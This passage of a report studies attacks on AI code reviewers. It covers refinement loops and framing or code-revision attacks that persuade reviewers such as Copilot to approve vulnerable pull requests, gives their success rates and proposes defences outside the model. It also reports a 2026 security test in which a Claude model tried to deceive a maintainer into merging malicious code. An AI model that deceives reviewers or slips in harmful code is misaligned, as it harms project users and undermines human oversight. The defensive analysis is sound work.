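In a refinement loop, a block for the wrong reason can give the attacker an easier objection to answer, as in the local-deep-research case. A reviewer that names the flaw and cites the code behind it makes this less likely. PRGuard's advantage could therefore be larger against repeated attempts than its similar blocking rate suggests, but the experiment used fixed PRs and did not test this.

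### Withholding explanations

Attackers can also use a precise diagnosis to work out what to fix or explain away. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* therefore recommends that reviewers give full feedback on ordinary problems but withhold the location and explanation when they find a security issue. In its experiments, attackers succeeded in 11.9% of cases when they learned only the verdict, compared with 20.8% when they received full feedback.

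Withholding the reviewer's explanation may hurt honest contributors more than attackers. Going from full feedback to the verdict alone removed 42% of the attackers' successes. In the SWE-Review experiment cited in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, leaving out the explanation cut the share of issues that agents resolved from 21% to 8%, a fall of about 62%. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results give no reason to think that attackers lose more. Honest authors also get less help with security problems, which are the ones a project most needs them to fix.

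The policy would do little against an attacker who can run a private copy of the reviewer and read its full review. Withholding could make more difference for a hosted tool if the vendor applied it to every account, including those attackers use for practice. CodeRabbit would also have to hide the searches it now posts with its reviews.

If a reviewer explains ordinary objections but rejects security problems without explanation, the attacker learns from the missing explanation that it has found one. The project could instead send the explanation privately to a maintainer, who could then decide how much to tell the contributor. Honest contributors could still get the details they need to fix their code, but maintainers would have to do some of the work that automated review was supposed to save. No study has measured whether such a policy would slow attackers more than it slowed everyone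 else.

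## AI review in real projects: merge rules, incidents and outside safeguards

A fooled AI reviewer does harm only if the project merges the change, so the risk depends on who or what checks the change after the AI approves it. In some projects, the only later check is by one person who has read the AI's summary. Since September 2026, projects on GitHub have been able to accept an AI's approval in place of a person's.

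### How much of the reviewing AI does

Published estimates of how common AI review is differ mainly because they count different things. According to a report by the company PullFlow, cited by Alexopoulos and colleagues, AI took part in reviewing one in seven PRs in late 2025. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* puts Copilot alone at more than one in five code reviews on the site, and reports that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every PR. One PR can have several reviews, so the two figures don't show growth from 14% to 20%. In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot review to very large PRs and to automatic reviews of PRs written by bots (GitHub, 2026).

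The share is much higher in projects that have adopted AI review. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed PRs from 207 open-source projects, with data up to February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI took part, after the first review by a language model, and after the first review by an AI agent that could look up context or run tools. They also grouped the projects by how quickly AI reviewers had spread.

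| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | PRs with an AI agent reviewer, last period | Change in review time, days per 1,000 lines | Change in PRs with a warning sign, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | −2.5 | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Early, starting with language models | 22% | 93% | −0.1 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| Late and quickly, with agents | 32% | 76% | −4.5 | +2.5 (not significant) |

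The last two columns compare the agent period with the period before AI. On average, weighted by group size, about 61% of PRs had an agent reviewer. Zhong and colleagues started with 2,490 active projects and kept only those with more than 400 reviewed PRs in each of the three periods, so this average doesn't describe open source in general.

Reviews became faster in two of the groups, but their measured quality did not improve. Zhong and colleagues judged quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a decision that took more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's PRs. This is a crude measure, because more than 80% of PRs already showed at least one sign before AI was introduced.

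One reviewer handled most of the author's work in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of reviews involving agents. An AI that reviews every PR meets that condition automatically, so the higher rate is poor evidence that reviews got worse. But an attacker can use this predictability, because a contributor who knows which reviewer will read the PR knows which one to practise on.

### Where people still look

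A human approval can depend almost entirely on the AI's reading of the code. Zhong and colleagues found two common patterns in which an agent opened the review or several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of those pull requests, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. After an agent summarised one bug fix, the human wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it. The project's records would show a human review, but that review would have given very little protection if the agent's summary had repeated an attacker's false account.

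Changes written by AI often get even less human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written PRs in the same repositories. Most of the AI-generated PRs received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People often took part by steering an agent, without assessing the code independently.

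*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged PRs in 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of the PRs with no trace of AI authorship had a recorded review, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written PRs. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific accounts probably caused it. For accounts that submit large numbers of PRs automatically, the rate fell below 30%, so most of their merged PRs entered the code without a recorded review.

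Developers often reject AI reviewers' objections. In 31,073 cases where developers responded to CodeRabbit, across 10,191 PRs in 239 repositories, they rejected its comments in 56.3%, accepted them in 36.4% and started a discussion in 7.3%. Most of the rejected comments were false alarms, redundant, outside the scope of the change or at odds with what the developers intended. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, also found that discussions between people about human-written code led to code changes more often than discussions involving AI agents.

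These results are about an AI reviewer's objections, whereas a framing attack is meant to get its approval. A developer who dismisses half of the reviewer's objections may still trust its approvals, because a clean review gives no reason to check the code again.

### What field data can show about attacks

These figures don't measure how often a false description gets a vulnerable change into a real project. To count such cases, researchers would need to know which merged changes were vulnerable and which of their authors had lied. Measures of the review process can't replace that knowledge, because a successful framing attack looks like an orderly contribution, with a small diff, a full description and a quick decision. Any failed drafts stay in the attacker's private copy. Most of the warning signs that Zhong and colleagues used would therefore be absent.

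The signals that GitHub uses to improve Copilot have a similar gap. GitHub tracks how developers react to comments and whether authors resolve the flagged issues before merging. When Copilot misses a vulnerability, developers have no comment to react to. In a code-revision attack, the contributor resolves the flagged issue but keeps the vulnerability, which would count as a good result under the second signal. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, and these would include both sound changes and any attacks that it missed completely.

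Field data are more useful for studying how AI reviewers treat honest work, which the attack experiments mostly left out. The CodeRabbit responses show that false alarms are common, but an unwanted comment is a much smaller problem than a blocked PR.

In the main study, the same model wrote and reviewed the Claude Code attacks, so it might have been lenient with its own style. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on PRs written by Copilot and 1.49 on PRs written by other companies' AI products. Two of the other three reviewers showed a similar gap, and OpenAI's Codex showed almost none. A minority of PRs with very many comments produced most of the difference. These results show no sign of leniency, but comment counts don't measure whether the reviewer approved the change or found its real flaws.

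### When an AI approval counts towards a merge

Administrators decide whether Copilot can give one of the approvals a project requires before a merge. The feature is still in public preview. According to GitHub's changelog entry announcing it, a company can forbid such approvals across all its organisations or let each organisation decide. An organisation can enable them for selected repositories, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. By default, Copilot's assessment of a PR doesn't count towards the requirement.

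With the feature enabled, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation. If the project requires one approval, no person has to review the code at all. The effect on an attacker's chances is

advisory verdict: P(merge) = P(AI approves) × P(person approves, given that the AI did)

binding verdict: P(merge) = P(AI approves)

The second line assumes that whoever merges the change does so without reading it. Suppose the AI approves 8% of vulnerable changes, about the rate for rewritten descriptions against Sonnet 5 in the October experiment, and a human reviewer would let a quarter of those through. The attacker then succeeds 2% of the time if the AI's verdict is advisory and 8% of the time if it is binding. The quarter is illustrative, because the experiments did not include human reviewers. If people approve nearly everything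 the AI approves, the two rates are almost the same, and an advisory verdict is close to binding in practice.

If a project requires two approvals and Copilot supplies one, only one person has to approve the change instead of two, and that person may read Copilot's assessment first.

A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, so a contributor can't get harmless code approved and then replace it with harmful code. The contributor can, however, keep trying for approval by requesting new reviews.

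Scripts can now also request Copilot reviews through GitHub's APIs and choose how thorough each should be, according to the changelog entry *Copilot code review: API support and new default effort level* (2 October 2026). GitHub says this lets teams start reviews from their own tools, but it also removes a manual step from a refinement loop. GitHub estimates that a review at the default level, called Balanced, uses between $0.25 and $5 in credits, so a first draft and ten revisions would cost between about $3 and $55. Whether the loop would work is unknown, since the main study tested Copilot only with single descriptions and an option based on GPT-4.

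Copilot has also changed in ways that could make it harder to persuade. GitHub's *Copilot code review: API management and review overview updates* (6 November 2026) says that Balanced reviews now use three reviewer models and a fourth that combines their findings. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a new Max tier with eight review agents. Several reviewers help most when they make different mistakes, as the *CyberDual* results with models from two companies suggest. They help less if one plausible argument persuades them all, or if the model that combines the findings discards the one correct objection.

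Two other changes could hide useful evidence from a maintainer. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot now marks its own comments as resolved when it finds that a later commit has addressed them. On later reviews of the same PR, it also collapses and then hides findings unrelated to the latest changes. Both features spare honest authors stale comments. In the code-revision attacks, however, reviewers often judged that a repair had fixed the problem when the exploit still worked. A maintainer who saw only resolved comments would have no prompt to check. Full re-review, one of the defences in the October experiment, examines the whole PR again instead.

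### Bad code that got past people

Attackers exploited trust and presentation before projects used AI reviewers. One example is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes for about two years and became a maintainer after other accounts complained that the existing one was too slow. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with the backdoor. The malicious code was inside files that looked like test data, and a script needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating unusually slow logins.

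Alexopoulos and colleagues cite the case as an example of malicious code presented as ordinary maintenance. Unlike the outside attacker in their experiments, Jia Tan could already merge changes and publish releases. A PR reviewer, human or AI, could not have seen the part of the backdoor that never appeared in the repository.

The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" are a closer match. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent Linux kernel developers small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but could also introduce vulnerabilities, to test whether reviewers would notice. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, the patches partly bypassed the kernel's review. In April 2021, a senior kernel maintainer barred the university from contributing, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. Their method resembles code revision more than framing alone, because the reviewer can confirm that the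 minor fix is real.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 security test in which a Claude model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the change. The target was a person rather than an AI reviewer, and the attacker was an agent under test, so the incident is not evidence that criminals are using refinement loops against AI reviewers. The experiments on refinement loops don't show whether criminals are doing this either, because the researchers ran them on private copies and benchmarks.

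### Safeguards outside the model

A project can add checks that work even when an attacker has misled the AI reviewer. Most of these checks are recommendations based on how the attacks work. The evidence for regression tests and review limits comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

| Safeguard | What it should stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for sensitive files | A merge of those files on the AI's word alone | Recommendation |
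| No AI-only merges for unknown contributors | The outsider's attack in the main study | Recommendation |
| Alert when a change reverses a security fix | Direct reversals, however the author describes them | Recommendation |
| A regression test kept with each fix | The return of the same flaw by the tested route | Indirect measurements |
| A limit on repeated reviews | Long exchanges with the project's own reviewer | Indirect measurements |
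| Review by two people | One approver who is fooled or dishonest | Requirement in a standard, effect not measured here |

**Sensitive files.** GitHub's path setting lets a project prevent Copilot from approving changes to chosen files. Login and permission code are obvious choices, but the project's past security fixes may be a better guide. If a rule had covered every file changed by those fixes, a person would have reviewed the reversals in the main study, except where the code had since moved.

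The list should also include security tests, workflow files and the AI's own instructions, because a contributor who can change those can weaken other checks. According to GitHub, Copilot does not review some file types, including dependency lists, log files and SVG images, so a person needs to review those.

**Unknown contributors.** Copilot's approval settings can vary by repository and file path, so a project that wants to treat newcomers differently may have to write its own rule. The November update makes this easier because GitHub's API now explicitly identifies Copilot's reviews. A script could block a first-time contributor's PR if its only approval came from Copilot.

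Some projects filter PRs automatically, mainly to cope with low-quality AI contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes a bot that flags PRs based on the author's profile and others that close a PR if its description contains no proof of testing. A filter that only checks for such text would hardly slow a framing attack, since the attacker's model can write whatever the template requires. An author's record takes longer to fake, but relying on it delays honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can build one, as in the XZ case.

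**Reversed fixes.** An alert for a reversed fix needs no judgment about the author's intentions. In a simple version, the project would store the lines that each security fix added. If *F* is that set of lines and *D* is the set of lines that a new PR deletes, the alert would compare

overlap = |*F* ∩ *D*| ÷ |*F*|

with a threshold, and send any PR above it to a person along with the original security notice. For a fix that worked by removing dangerous code, the comparison would run the other way, from the lines the fix deleted to the lines the PR adds. The author's text plays no part in the calculation, so rewriting the description wouldn't change the result.

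Ordinary restructuring would set off some false alarms, because moving a function to another file deletes its lines from the original. The alert would also miss new vulnerabilities and code that restores the old flaw in a different form. It is useful mainly because it shows the old fix to the person deciding. Access to that evidence was not enough in the main study, where Claude Code could search the version history and still approved all 17 of its cases.

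If a project keeps a regression test for each security fix and requires tests to pass before merging, a failed test blocks the merge whatever the reviewer decides. The closest measurement comes from the October defence experiment, where a reviewer given a working exploit caught 29 of 33 attacks. An automatic test would avoid some of that reviewer's misses, such as when it ran a test for a different flaw, but would cover only the inputs the test's author thought of. An attacker can also delete the test in the same PR, so test files should be on the list of files that need human approval.

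**Repeated reviews.** GitHub has a setting that lets only authorised users request Copilot reviews, including through the API. Reviews triggered by the project's own rules still run, so a project that automatically reviews every new commit would also need to limit those.

In the October code-revision attack, a limit of two reviews would have prevented 11 of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5. This is a rough estimate of what a cap could achieve, because an attacker who knew about the limit might have used the first two attempts better. Honest contributors sometimes need a third review, so passing the PR to a person at that point would be fairer than closing it. A cap on the public project would not affect an attacker who rehearses on a private copy.

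**Two-person review.** SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework run under the Open Source Security Foundation, requires review by two trusted people at the highest level of its rules for source code. It defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation, so an AI approval doesn't count towards the two. A PR from an authorised project member needs review by one other member, while an outsider's PR needs two reviewers from the project.

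In the XZ case, such a rule would have required Jia Tan to get a second person's approval for changes to the repository, but not for files added only to the release package. The protection also depends on both people reading the code. If two maintainers approve a change based on the same AI summary, they satisfy the rule, but the project doesn't get two independent checks.

The monitoring company Datadog has built BewAIre, which uses a language model to look for malicious pull requests (PRs) in Datadog's own repositories. Such a detector looks for signs of an attack, whereas a code reviewer mostly looks for mistakes, so it could help with a PR whose description contradicts its code. However, a reversed security fix can look like routine cleanup, and a detector that reads the author's text can be misled by the same false arguments as the reviewer. It is better used as an extra source of alerts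 than as a replacement for the other safeguards.

Most of these measures give more work to maintainers, who are already short of time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that features of a PR's description are associated with how much human reviewers engage and whether the project merges the change. Those associations don't prove that a good description sways people, but they are a reason to show human reviewers the code and the alerts before the author's account of them.
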